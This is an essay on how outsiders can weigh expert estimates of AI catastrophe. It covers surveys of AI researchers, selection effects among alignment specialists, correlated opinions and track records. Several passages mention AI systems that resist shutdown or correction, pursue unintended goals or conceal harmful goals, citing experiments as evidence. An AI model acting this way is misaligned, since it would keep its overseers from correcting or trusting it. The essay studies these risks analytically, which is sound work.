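Specialists have different information: the known ways training can go wrong, the methods people have tried for correcting it, and the objections to each. They also claim to be good at judging how much this matters, but outsiders have less evidence for that claim. Knowing a lot about a subject does not guarantee good judgement about it. *Deference for Bayesians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many experts rely too heavily on published studies and too little on theory, common sense and evidence from related areas. Alignment specialists may well have the opposite fault, since for years they had plenty of theory and few systems to test it on. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* goes much further, claiming that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices.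 That can't be right for every subject, because weather forecasters do better than people guessing. Still, it is a reason to ask for evidence of good judgement separately from evidence of knowledge.

A person can also be trusted on one topic only. *Local Trust*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of the US National Weather Service, whose forecasts deserve attention for rain but not for share prices in ten years. Trusting someone also doesn't require adopting their exact probabilities. The post describes a forecaster called Alice who is excellent but slightly overconfident, so when she says 75% you should believe 70%. You would still do better to let her place your bets on rain than to place them using only what you believed before hearing from her. A layperson could likewise trust specialists on how AI systems come to have goals while lowering their percentages somewhat.

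### Three questions instead of one

"Will AI cause an existential catastrophe?" is too broad a question for any one kind of expertise. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, divides the argument for catastrophe into six premises, but three questions are enough to identify which experts are relevant to each part. Will developers build very capable systems? If they do, will some of those systems have harmful goals? If so, will society fail to respond in time?

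Other AI researchers are best placed to answer the question about capabilities, because it depends on what current methods can do and what might replace them. But progress also depends on money, chips and electricity, which economists and engineers may understand better. In its last two surveys, AI Impacts found gaps of more than fifty years between AI researchers' answers to two nearly equivalent questions about automation, which suggests that their predicted dates deserve much less confidence than their knowledge of methods.

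Whether training will produce harmful goals is the question closest to the specialists' own work, but it also depends on details of training that other AI researchers may know better. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) discusses experts who judge questions outside their own field without that field's evidence, its skills, or both. Ballantyne points out that many important questions need the evidence and skills of several fields at once, so an expert from any one of them can trespass without noticing. The question about harmful goals is one of these. A computer-vision researcher who has never read the alignment literature is trespassing when he calls the worry absurd, and so is an alignment theorist who makes confident claims about training without having trained a large model.

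Whether society will respond in time depends on companies, governments and public opinion. Historians of regulation, security officials and political scientists know something about these, and superforecasters have experience judging similar questions. Alignment specialists have no general advantage here, although those who work inside AI companies can see how their employers treat warnings. But a specialist who gives a 50% chance of extinction is also making a judgement about how society will respond, perhaps without having thought about it for long.

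The overall probability is the product of the three answers, provided each one assumes the answers before it. The percentages in the table below are all invented. The last column shows, for each question, the answer from the group best placed to give it.

| | A specialist | A superforecaster | Best-placed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build very capable systems | 90% | 60% | 80% (AI researchers) |
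| Some have harmful goals, if developers build them | 60% | 20% | 60% (specialists) |
| Society fails to respond in time, if some have harmful goals | 50% | 10% | 10% (superforecasters) |
| Catastrophe | 27% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

Accepting everything the specialist believes about goals still gives a figure far below the specialist's own. It also gives four times the superforecaster's.

The combination is flawed because a superforecaster who thinks harmful goals are unlikely may be imagining fairly mild failures when estimating how society would respond. The systems that specialists fear would conceal their goals, making a timely response harder. Elga's correction therefore applies again, and the layperson should use the 10% only if the superforecaster would still give it after accepting the specialist's description of the systems. If the superforecaster would then say 30%, the last column comes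 to about 14%. People seldom publish estimates made under someone else's assumptions, so it is worth asking for them.

### What AI researchers know about alignment

Field surveyed AI researchers on how well they know the specialists' ideas. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. The respondents rated how well they knew four machine learning terms and four alignment terms, and how far they agreed with nine statements, which Field had drawn from the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers.

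On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety researchers' average of 1.57 was less than half that of academics or people in industry. The answers to other statements, on the same five-point scale, help to locate the disagreement. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
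|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

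The groups disagree least on whether drives such as self-preservation will emerge, although this is one of the specialists' most distinctive ideas. They disagree much more on how soon AGI might arrive, whether existing methods can produce it, and whether an off switch would work. So part of the specialists' greater alarm comes from their views on capabilities, where other AI researchers' opinions deserve at least as much weight. But these answers predate most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, and some academics who doubted existing methods may since have changed their minds.

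Many respondents barely knew the specialists' vocabulary. Of all respondents, 63% (and 70% of academics) had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the claim that a system would resist being switched off. Across all respondents, 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and a third had at most heard of the alignment problem itself.

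People who knew these ideas also tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, a layperson should discount the sceptics' testimony considerably, since many of them would be rejecting research they had never examined.

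The data support this only weakly. Part of the difference exists because the people who know alignment terms include the safety researchers. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and the 15% of them who agreed with the statement amount to about four people. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers who all disagreed, then four of the other 16 agreed, or 25%. That is still below 41%, but 16 people is a very small sample. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

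People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook term for choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data, though many of them probably do this in their work. 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge, so at least about one in seven respondents accepted something close to instrumental convergence while barely knowing the term.

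Field also tested more directly whether sceptics are unworried because they haven't met the arguments. If so, reading the arguments should change some minds. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages. In one, Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, explained why alignment is a problem. The second was Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies in general, and the third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED news story about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

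The readers became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's passage the most convincing, yet it didn't clearly move them more than the news story did. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. The reading took less than five minutes, and even a strong argument can't be expected to change many minds in that time. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or roughly 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

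The survey's evidence about specialists is even weaker. Only about ten safety researchers took part, and fewer seem to have rated the statements. All nine of their published averages are multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimal places, which suggests that seven people answered. The gap on whether the risks are overstated is probably not a fluke, because if one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1, the average would have risen only to 2.14. But most of the safety researchers came through one fellowship, which also funded the survey, so we can't infer from their answers what specialists in general believe or how much they disagree with one another. We also can't tell whether learning about alignment made these people worried, or whether they learned about it because they were already worried.

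### The astrology objection

Familiarity with a field's concepts isn't expertise about the world. In a public survey about astrology, people who could explain what a natal chart is would probably believe in astrology more than those who couldn't, and professional astrologers would believe in it most. That wouldn't show that sceptics need to read more astrology. A sceptic can say that Field's results likewise establish only familiarity with the concepts of alignment.

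Goldman distinguishes between a field's primary and secondary questions. The primary questions are the ones its students want to answer, such as whether the position of Mars at a person's birth affects their character. The secondary questions are about the existing evidence and arguments, and what prominent people in the field think of them. Someone who knows a great deal about the secondary questions is an expert in the weak sense. Expertise in the strong sense also requires many true beliefs about the primary questions, which astrologers lack. Knowing more than most people isn't enough for strong expertise either. *What Do Experts Know* gives the example of an undergraduate who has taken one chemistry course and knows more chemistry than most people, but isn't a chemistry expert. Similarly, alignment specialists could understand AI catastrophe better than anyone else and still not well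 enough to estimate its probability.

How easily an outsider can tell which sort of expert a specialist is depends on the field. C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020) observes that some fields have a test anyone can apply. You can see that a good mechanic's cars run without knowing anything about engines. In other fields, which Nguyen calls cognitive islands, it takes expertise to recognise an expert. A novice there has to choose experts using beliefs that may already be mistaken. Those experts then reinforce the mistakes, and the novice grows steadily more confident despite reasoning conscientiously. The reader who worried in 2022 that the right blogs could alarm them about almost anything had noticed this danger.

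No outsider can check the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe in time for the answer to be useful. But specialists also make claims about present systems, and some of those can be tested. They described how a system might learn the wrong goal from good examples before experimenters produced an agent that did so, going to a coin's old location after the coin had been moved. They also long predicted that capable systems would sometimes act to avoid being switched off or corrected. By 2026 an international group of researchers considered behaviour that undermines control a practical challenge for safety testing. Astrology has no comparable record of predictions. When researchers have asked astrologers to match birth charts to people, the astrologers have done about as well as guessing.

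This is a good reply to the claim that alignment might be like astrology, but it supports only part of what specialists believe. The experiments are evidence that specialists know something about how AI systems acquire unintended goals. They are weaker evidence about much more capable systems, which may be easier or harder to correct. Some of the results also have other explanations. Language models learn from text that includes many stories about machines resisting shutdown, so a model that resists may be imitating the stories. Experiments on models also don't test whether governments would act in time.

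Alignment also differs from astrology in how experts in neighbouring fields regard it. Astronomers know a lot about the planets, and they reject astrology almost unanimously. If alignment were similarly empty, we would expect AI researchers to reject it, since they know the systems it is about. Some do, but most of Field's respondents thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. In AI Impacts' much larger surveys, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. On the whole, AI researchers think specialists are working on a real problem, although most don't think disaster is likely.

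Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) offers a more systematic way to make such comparisons. Anderson wanted criteria that an ordinary person with an internet connection could apply, and illustrated them with climate change. The layperson first ranks people by expertise, from those with no scientific training, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers whose work others in the field recognise. The layperson then checks for dishonesty, such as undisclosed conflicts of interest or misquoted opponents, and for irresponsibility, such as avoiding peer review or repeating a claim without answering its critics. Finally, the layperson looks at whether the people who pass these checks agree.

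This works well for climate change, because there is an obvious field to rank people in and its members largely agree. For AI catastrophe, the ranking depends on which field one chooses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught and has published mostly outside peer-reviewed journals, would rank low in machine learning and high in alignment, while LeCun would rank near the top of machine learning and much lower in alignment. Anderson's checks can still remove the people on both sides who misrepresent their opponents or ignore every reply, but many careful people who disagree remain. They come closest to a consensus that the problem deserves serious research, which a layperson can reasonably accept on their authority, but they have no consensus on how probable a catastrophe is.

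## Correcting for selection and for shared sources

The people who have studied AI alignment longest tend to give the highest estimates of risk. How much weight their estimates deserve depends on how they came to study the subject and how many of them reached their views independently.

### Who becomes a specialist

People who think the risk from AI is high are more likely to make a career of reducing it. This creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the opinion a survey measures also influences who belongs to the surveyed group. If only people who were already worried became specialists, their worry would be worthless as evidence. Weaker selection leaves it some value, and a small model shows how much.

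Suppose a large pool of competent judges have all read the case for danger. If the danger is real, meaning that alignment is about as hard as the pessimists believe, 80% of them end up pessimistic. If it isn't, 30% do. The opinion of one judge picked at random is then useful evidence. A pessimistic opinion is about 2.7 times (0.8/0.3) as likely if the danger is real, and an optimistic one is 3.5 times (0.7/0.2) as likely if it isn't.

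Now suppose pessimists are five times as likely as optimists to enter the field. If the danger is real, 80 of every 100 judges are pessimists and 20 are optimists. Pessimistic specialists then outnumber optimistic ones 400 to 20, so they make up 95% of the field. If the danger isn't real, 30 of every 100 judges are pessimists, the ratio among specialists is 150 to 70, and pessimists make up 68% of the field. The likelihood ratio of one specialist's pessimism is therefore 95/68, or 1.4. Someone who starts with a 5% credence that the danger is real should move to about 12% after hearing from a randomly chosen judge who is pessimistic, but only to about 7% after hearing from a pessimistic specialist.

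An optimistic specialist, by contrast, becomes stronger evidence. Optimists are 5% of the field if the danger is real and 32% if it isn't, so meeting one is 6.7 to 1 evidence against the danger, compared with 3.5 to 1 for an optimist from the general pool. A field that attracts pessimists will contain many optimists only if optimists are common among the people it draws from. A layperson should still check why a specialist is optimistic and how optimistic they are. Specialists who are optimistic because they expect their own method to work have a stake in that belief, and in some circles a person who puts the risk at 5% is considered an optimist.

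### When nobody knows how strong the selection is

The factor of five was an assumption, and nobody has measured the real one. Suppose a survey finds that 90% of specialists are pessimistic, or nine pessimists to each optimist. Selection multiplies the ratio of pessimists to optimists in the pool. If the danger is real, the pool has four pessimists to each optimist, and a selection factor of 2.25 turns that into nine. If it isn't, the pool has three pessimists to every seven optimists, and a factor of 21 also gives nine. The survey fits both hypotheses equally well, and surveying ten times as many specialists wouldn't help distinguish them.

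With these numbers, the reassuring hypothesis requires selection about nine times as strong as the alarming one does, whatever share of pessimists the survey finds. So a layperson can still learn something from the survey if they have a view about how strong selection is likely to be. The survey is no evidence of danger if a factor of 21 seems as plausible as one of 2.25, but it favours the danger by about four to one if 21 seems only a quarter as plausible.

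In Bensinger's 2021 survey, 91% of respondents gave at least 10% on the question about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, which is odds of about ten to one. Among AI Impacts' respondents in 2024, 51% gave at least 10% on the extinction question, or about one to one. If the two groups had answered the same question, tenfold selection would account for the entire difference, leaving none to be explained by the specialists' greater knowledge. The questions and the years were different, so the figure of ten is very approximate. This explanation also depends on whether academic fields ever select that strongly.

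### Philosophers of religion

At least one field may show this kind of selection. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, has twice surveyed professional philosophers. Feser (2009) posted a breakdown of the answers to the first survey's question about God. Of all the faculty surveyed, 14.6% accepted or leaned towards theism and 72.8% towards atheism. Of those specialising in the philosophy of religion, 72.3% accepted or leaned towards theism and 19.1% towards atheism. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, a blog essay on the 2020 survey, reports a similar pattern, with 69.5% for theism among the specialists and 66.95% for atheism among all respondents.

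In the first survey, the odds of being a theist were about twenty times as high for philosophers of religion as for other philosophers. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) lists two later surveys that included more specialists, and in both the odds were about nine times as high. These ratios are similar in size to the gap between alignment specialists and other AI researchers.

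Believers and atheists explain the gap differently, and both explanations have parallels in the AI debate. Specialists may favour theism because they know the arguments for God best and the arguments are good, or because believers are more likely to specialise in those arguments. Feser's breakdown offers slight evidence against the first explanation. Specialists in medieval and Renaissance philosophy also spend much of their time with authors who tried to prove that God exists, yet only 29.4% of them favoured theism. But that group may have included as few as 17 people, since all three of its percentages are close to multiples of one-seventeenth.

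De Cruz's own survey is more useful, because she asked philosophers of religion why they chose the field. Of the 139 whose answers she analysed, 44% mentioned their upbringing, religious identity or religious experience. Only 7% said they wanted to defend or spread their faith, so most of the selection needn't involve an intention to argue for a fixed conclusion. She also asked whether their beliefs had changed, and found that 17 had lost their religious belief and 13 had gained one.

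Far more people began as believers than as non-believers, so more could lose their faith. The slight lean towards atheism in those numbers therefore doesn't show that studying the arguments favours it. Among the 118 respondents who were theists, atheists or agnostics at the time of the survey, 12 of the 33 non-believers had once believed, and 11 of the 85 theists had once not. If nobody else changed position, 86 of the 118 started as believers. About 14% of those lost their faith, while 34% of the 32 who started as non-believers became theists. The number of believers barely changed, from 86 to 85.

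So in this sample, the specialists were mostly theists because theists had entered the field. That doesn't refute theism, and the higher rate of conversion towards belief is some evidence for it. The evidence is weak because De Cruz could only ask people who were still in the field, and a philosopher who loses their faith may well move to another subject.

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) also tracks people who answered both PhilPapers surveys. Between 2009 and 2020, this group's support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points. These are net figures, so people who switched in opposite directions would cancel out, but Bourget and Chalmers take them to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. When opinion in a profession shifts, much of the change may come from newcomers.

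The comparison with AI is imperfect, because few people inherit a view about AI from their parents, and hardly anyone had one before meeting an argument about it. Many specialists joined the field because they read the case for danger and found it convincing. Their judgement is some evidence for that case, but a survey of specialists leaves out everyone who read the same essays, was unconvinced, and stayed in other work.

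### Generalists have a history too

*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* also argues that if undergraduate philosophy seems hostile to religion, religious students will tend to go elsewhere, and the profession as a whole will fill up with atheists. The majority view among generalists would then reflect who stayed in the field, just as the majority view among specialists does. Specialists in alignment could make the same argument about generalist optimism. The essay offers no data on students, and its writer came to theism by studying these arguments, but the mechanism is plausible.

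Similarly, a machine learning researcher who becomes seriously worried about AI may move into safety work, and so may a forecaster who becomes worried. Those who remain will be calmer on average than the original group was.

This is a fair reply, but departures can greatly change the small group they go to while barely changing the large one they come from. If half of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted were pessimists, and 1,000 more pessimists had already left for safety work, adding them back would raise the pessimists' share only from 50% to 52%. Those same 1,000 people could make up most of the safety field.

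Superforecasters are a much smaller group, so a few departures could matter more, and other kinds of selection affect them as well. People who expect little change often do well on the short-term questions that earned superforecasters their title. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting connected with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and in which concern about AI is common. This difference could mean that the experts' social circle alarmed them or that the superforecasters had not met the best arguments, and the figures don't favour either reading.

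### Money, status and jobs

Sceptics often add that alignment researchers would lose salaries, grants and standing if everybody decided that AI was safe. Specialists reply that safety research is a poor route to wealth and fame, and that AI companies have far more money that depends on people believing their products are safe. Both are right about the other's incentives. But incentives explain either side's view equally well, and would do the same in disputes about climate change or nuclear war, so we can't use them to tell who is mistaken.

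How much an incentive weakens testimony depends on how many people would say the same thing whatever they believed. In the same pool of judges, without selection, half of the specialists might express alarm regardless of their private opinion. The probability of hearing alarm would then be 90% if the danger is real and 65% if it isn't, so the ratio would fall from 2.7 to about 1.4. Fivefold selection caused nearly the same loss. If half of the engineers at AI companies offered reassurance regardless of their opinion, the ratio for their reassurance would fall from 3.5 to 1.4.

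A statement against the speaker's interest loses none of its weight as evidence. If half of the engineers would reassure the public no matter what, an engineer who expresses alarm must belong to the other half, so the alarm keeps its full ratio of 2.7. But interests are often mixed. Hubinger has a reason to be reassuring because his employer, Anthropic, sells AI, but he also has a reason to express alarm because his alignment team matters more if the danger is serious. Some critics also suspect companies of advertising the danger because it makes their products sound powerful. When incentives are this mixed, a layperson can do little except give extra weight to people whose statements their employer won't like.

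### Which arguments get made

Selection also affects arguments. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere points out that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into finding arguments that it isn't. Sempere quotes colleagues at Samotsvety, a forecasting group, who compare this to Christian apologetics. Full-time defenders of Christianity far outnumber full-time critics, so a fair-minded newcomer will find the defenders have an answer to everything.

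People who think the case for AI danger is nonsense rarely devote a career to rebutting it. They bounce off, as Sempere's colleagues put it. Those who do may include neuroscientists, engineers and policy experts whose objections would be valuable. If someone pressed them to explain their objections, their first attempts would probably be poor and specialists would have good replies. But after several years of work, their case might be much more competitive.

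Sempere also describes how specialists win arguments one person at a time. Each newcomer has a different reason for doubt, and a specialist can usually talk each of them out of it. Yet ten doubts that look weak separately may be strong together. If each has a 10% chance of being right even after the specialist's reply, and they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If any one of them were enough to defeat the whole argument, the argument would probably fail. Specialists can answer that real objections overlap, and that there are several routes to disaster, so ruling one out needn't remove the danger. Even so, winning ten separate conversations is much weaker evidence for their argument than it feels.

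The same imbalance exists where most advocates are right. One of Sempere's colleagues recalls that defenders of evolution had answers ready for every creationist objection, and evolution is true. A one-sided supply of arguments therefore doesn't count against the conclusion, but it means that arguing better is only weak evidence of being right. Sempere's doubts were aimed at people who put the probability of doom at 80%. After setting them out, Sempere puts it at around 10%, which is no lower than the median AI researcher's answer in 2024.

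### Does more study make people more pessimistic?

Some people who work on alignment go further and claim that the longer and harder people think about the problem, the more pessimistic they become, and that time spent on a question is the best guide to whose answer to trust. They add that if selection fully explained specialists' pessimism, many of them should have become less pessimistic after hearing every argument for optimism.

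Specialists may lean pessimistic partly because optimists are more likely to leave the field. Suppose 100 new specialists start work, half of them pessimists, and none ever changes their mind. Each year 5% of the remaining pessimists quit, and so do 20% of the remaining optimists, who see less point in the work. After five years 70% of those still in the field are pessimists, and after ten years 85% are. A survey would find a strong link between experience and pessimism, even though experience had not changed anyone's view.

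The claim also lacks good data. The slight correlation that Field found between familiarity and worry can't show which came first. Critics add that the same pattern would appear among people who work on pandemics, climate change or nuclear disarmament. If so, either all of those dangers are worse than outsiders think, or the pattern is weak evidence about any of them. The idea that study changes minds is plausible, since specialists do learn things, but it needs evidence from the same people at different times.

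### Evidence that gets round selection

The most direct way to correct for selection would be to record people's estimates before they enter the field and ask all of them again years later, including those who have left. If someone's estimate rises from 10% to 30% after they join, selection into the field can't explain the rise, though social pressure might. Sempere noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety organisations are based, often become more worried, and suspects that isolation from their old surroundings is a large part of the reason.

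Fellowship programmes could help show whether studying alignment makes people pessimistic or whether pessimists are more likely to study it. Applicants whom a programme narrowly rejects are probably about as worried as those it narrowly accepts. If the accepted group became much more pessimistic over the next few years and the rejected group didn't, time in the field would be the likely cause, although the comparison wouldn't show whether good arguments or the influence of colleagues had changed their minds.

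Changes of mind are also informative if someone counts them in both directions and knows how many people started on each side. De Cruz's philosophers show how misleading the raw numbers can be. News coverage makes the problem worse for AI, because reporters are more likely to cover a famous scientist who becomes frightened than a safety researcher who gradually becomes less worried.

Choosing people for a reason unrelated to their view of the danger avoids some of these problems. For example, of the three Turing Award winners, Hinton and Bengio are worried and LeCun is not. In the model of unselected judges, two pessimists and one optimist give a ratio of 2.7 × 2.7 / 3.5, or about 2, in favour of the danger. This is weak evidence because the three have known and influenced one another for decades, but it is a better kind of evidence than a head count of safety researchers.

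Assigning people to study the question would be better still. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament came fairly close to this, because the organisers chose AI as one of several risks for them to consider. After months of work they still gave a low median probability of an AI catastrophe, which counts against the idea that anyone who studies the question becomes alarmed. But they were not studying alignment full-time, and much has changed since 2022. Field randomly assigned reading passages, which was a cleaner experiment but lasted only minutes. Nobody seems to have paid a few dozen capable people with no stake in the answer to spend half a year on it, with some of them instructed to build the strongest sceptical case they could. Doing so would also start to address the shortage of arguments Sempere complains about.

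### Followers and leaders

Even a field free of selection could mislead someone who counts heads. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Write L for the fact that the leader believes a claim H, and F for the fact that a follower believes it too. Once the layperson knows L, the follower's agreement has the likelihood ratio

P(F | L and H) / P(F | L and not H)

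A follower who repeats everything the leader believes will agree with the leader whether or not H is true. The probability of agreement is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the leader's own belief. Goldman concludes that the number of people who agree matters only if the additional people have some ability of their own to tell whether the claim is true.

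Coady objects that followers choose their leaders. Someone who can't judge a claim may still be good at recognising who can, like a patient who knows nothing about surgery but has asked the right nurses which surgeon to see. Such a person's choice of leader is evidence about the leader. Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, argued in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that people can also take a belief from someone else without doing so blindly. They may check the source's reliability, watch for signs of a mistake, and give up the belief if they find one.

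Both replies fit Goldman's formula. If a follower would agree with the leader 95% of the time when the leader is right, but only 70% of the time when the leader is wrong, because the follower sometimes notices the error, then the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Coady's followers add similar evidence by choosing well whom to follow, but they add less if they all chose on the same grounds. If a hundred people trust a writer because the same forum admires that writer, their trust gives a layperson roughly as much evidence about the writer as one person's trust would.

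Alignment specialists' views are only partly independent of one another. Many of them first met the case for danger in the same few writings, but they also run experiments, criticise one another's arguments and disagree about which failure is most likely. Some critics find this disagreement suspicious, because people who offer many different arguments for one conclusion may have started with the conclusion. It could equally mean that they reached it by different routes. A layperson can sometimes tell which happened by asking a specialist which arguments they have abandoned, and whether their estimate of the risk fell when they did.

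### How many separate opinions?

For people who give numerical estimates, there is a formula for the loss. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Let n people make estimates whose errors all have the variance σ², and let any two people's errors have the correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The error of the average estimate then has the variance

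σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates has the variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| People | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 44 | 44 | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,580 | 1,580 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent respondents never exceeds 1/ρ, however many people a survey includes. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, Bensinger's survey of 44 people and AI Impacts' survey of 1,580 would each count as about two. The larger survey measures what AI researchers believe far more precisely, but it does little to correct a mistake they all share.

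The formula is exact only under its assumptions, but it shows roughly how dependence affects likelihood ratios. A hundred independent pessimists, each with a ratio of 2.7, would multiply the odds by a number more than 40 digits long, and no reasonable person would update that much on a survey. If they count as only two independent pessimists, the odds rise by a factor of about seven. If fivefold selection has also cut each person's ratio to 1.4, the factor is only about two, enough to raise a probability of 5% to about 9%.

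Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In one experiment, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine predicted how many pages of advertising it would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, those 13 forecasts were worth about 1.6 independent ones.

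These figures probably exaggerate the problem. They measure how closely the experts' answers moved together, but good experts' answers move together partly because they follow the truth, so agreement alone does not show shared error. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined expert panels on questions whose answers later became known, and found only modest dependence between experts in how close their central forecasts came to those answers. He also found that agreement within a panel did not predict how well it performed. A layperson should therefore trust a unanimous group no more than a divided one until they know why it is unanimous.

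Nobody can measure how correlated experts' errors about AI catastrophe are, because there are no outcomes to compare the estimates with, but Broomell and Budescu's model suggests what to look for. Two judges' opinions become more correlated when the pieces of information they use are correlated and when they weight those pieces similarly. Random carelessness makes opinions less correlated, so a low correlation is not always a good sign. In Broomell and Budescu's analysis, the overlap in information matters most.

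Alignment specialists share essays, conferences and employers, and their field is small enough that many know each other. Superforecasters share sources too: most rely on much the same public reports about AI, and many start from how often similar things have happened. In the 2022 tournament, the participants also saw a list of earlier estimates of AI risk and discussed the questions with each other. If past frequencies are misleading for an unprecedented technology, they will mislead nearly all the superforecasters in the same direction, and taking the median of their answers won't help. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, eighty superforecasters would be worth about three independent ones. Anyone who discounts the specialists' estimates because of their shared sources and ties has to apply the same discount to the superforecasters' estimates.

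The best person to consult next is therefore usually someone unlike those already consulted. If specialists' errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding an eleventh specialist to a group of ten raises the effective number from 1.82 to 1.83. Adding instead an equally reliable person whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.82. Even a somewhat less reliable outsider would be more useful than the eleventh specialist.

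### Independent impressions

Some of the dependence is avoidable because it comes from how people report their views. A person's independent impression is the probability they would give if they set aside what other people believe about the question. Their all-things-considered view also takes those beliefs into account. People should normally act on their all-things-considered view, since ignoring other competent people would be foolish. But someone who wants to combine several people's opinions needs their independent impressions.

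Suppose a prominent researcher puts the risk at 40%, and three colleagues who have each studied the question would put it at 4% on their own. The colleagues respect the researcher, so each moves halfway and reports 22%. An outsider who averages the four reported figures gets 26.5%, while the average of the four independent estimates is 13%. The outsider has in effect counted the researcher's opinion as 2.5 of the four, and cannot tell this from the reported figures. Deference to a prominent sceptic would pull the average down in the same way.

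Sempere raises this problem about people in the AI industry. An outsider would like to know what impression they get from working with the most advanced systems, but they may already have absorbed the safety community's concerns. Their worry would then partly repeat the specialists' opinion, and the outsider might mistake it for confirmation. They may also have picked up their colleagues' indifference.

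People can't fully separate their own views from their friends', and what they choose to read already reflects other people's opinions. But it is easy to partly separate the two. A group can write down its estimates before discussing them, and a survey can ask for one estimate that takes other people's opinions into account and one that doesn't. It also helps to distinguish, as Sempere does, the probability an argument gives from the probability a person should hold after allowing for flaws in the argument. If an argument gives 80%, but there is an even chance that its concepts don't fit real systems, and the person would say 5% in that case, their independent impression should be 42.5%.

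Labelling the figures would also prevent some misunderstandings in public. A researcher may share a bold independent impression with colleagues who know how to use it, then see a newspaper report it as their settled belief about whether everyone will die. Most published estimates of AI risk carry no such label, and the most important question a reader can ask about one is how much of it came from other people's views.

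## Checking track records

A good track record can outweigh doubts about selection and shared sources. A surgeon may have chosen her profession for odd reasons and learned everything from one teacher, but if her patients do well, neither fact matters much to the next patient. Forecasts about AI now have a track record too, but most of it covers how fast AI improves, and very little covers whether people will keep control of it.

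### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how often expert intuition fails. Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition succeeds, such as firefighting commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) mostly agreed, arguing that experience produces skilled judgement only if the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help predict it.

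An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after each assessment he felt sure he could predict how the candidate would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

Long-range political forecasting seems to be one of the hopeless environments. Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events, and by 2005 he had found that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the experts, because large historical developments depend on too many accidents. Technology may be easier to forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first AI Impacts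 survey, points out that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that longer-term progress has been impressively regular in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, and on some AI tasks.

Some parts of the alignment question meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions much better than others. Forecasts of AI capabilities meet them best, because trends are fairly regular and new test results arrive every few months. Forecasts of how governments and companies will respond are much more like those that Tetlock's experts got wrong.

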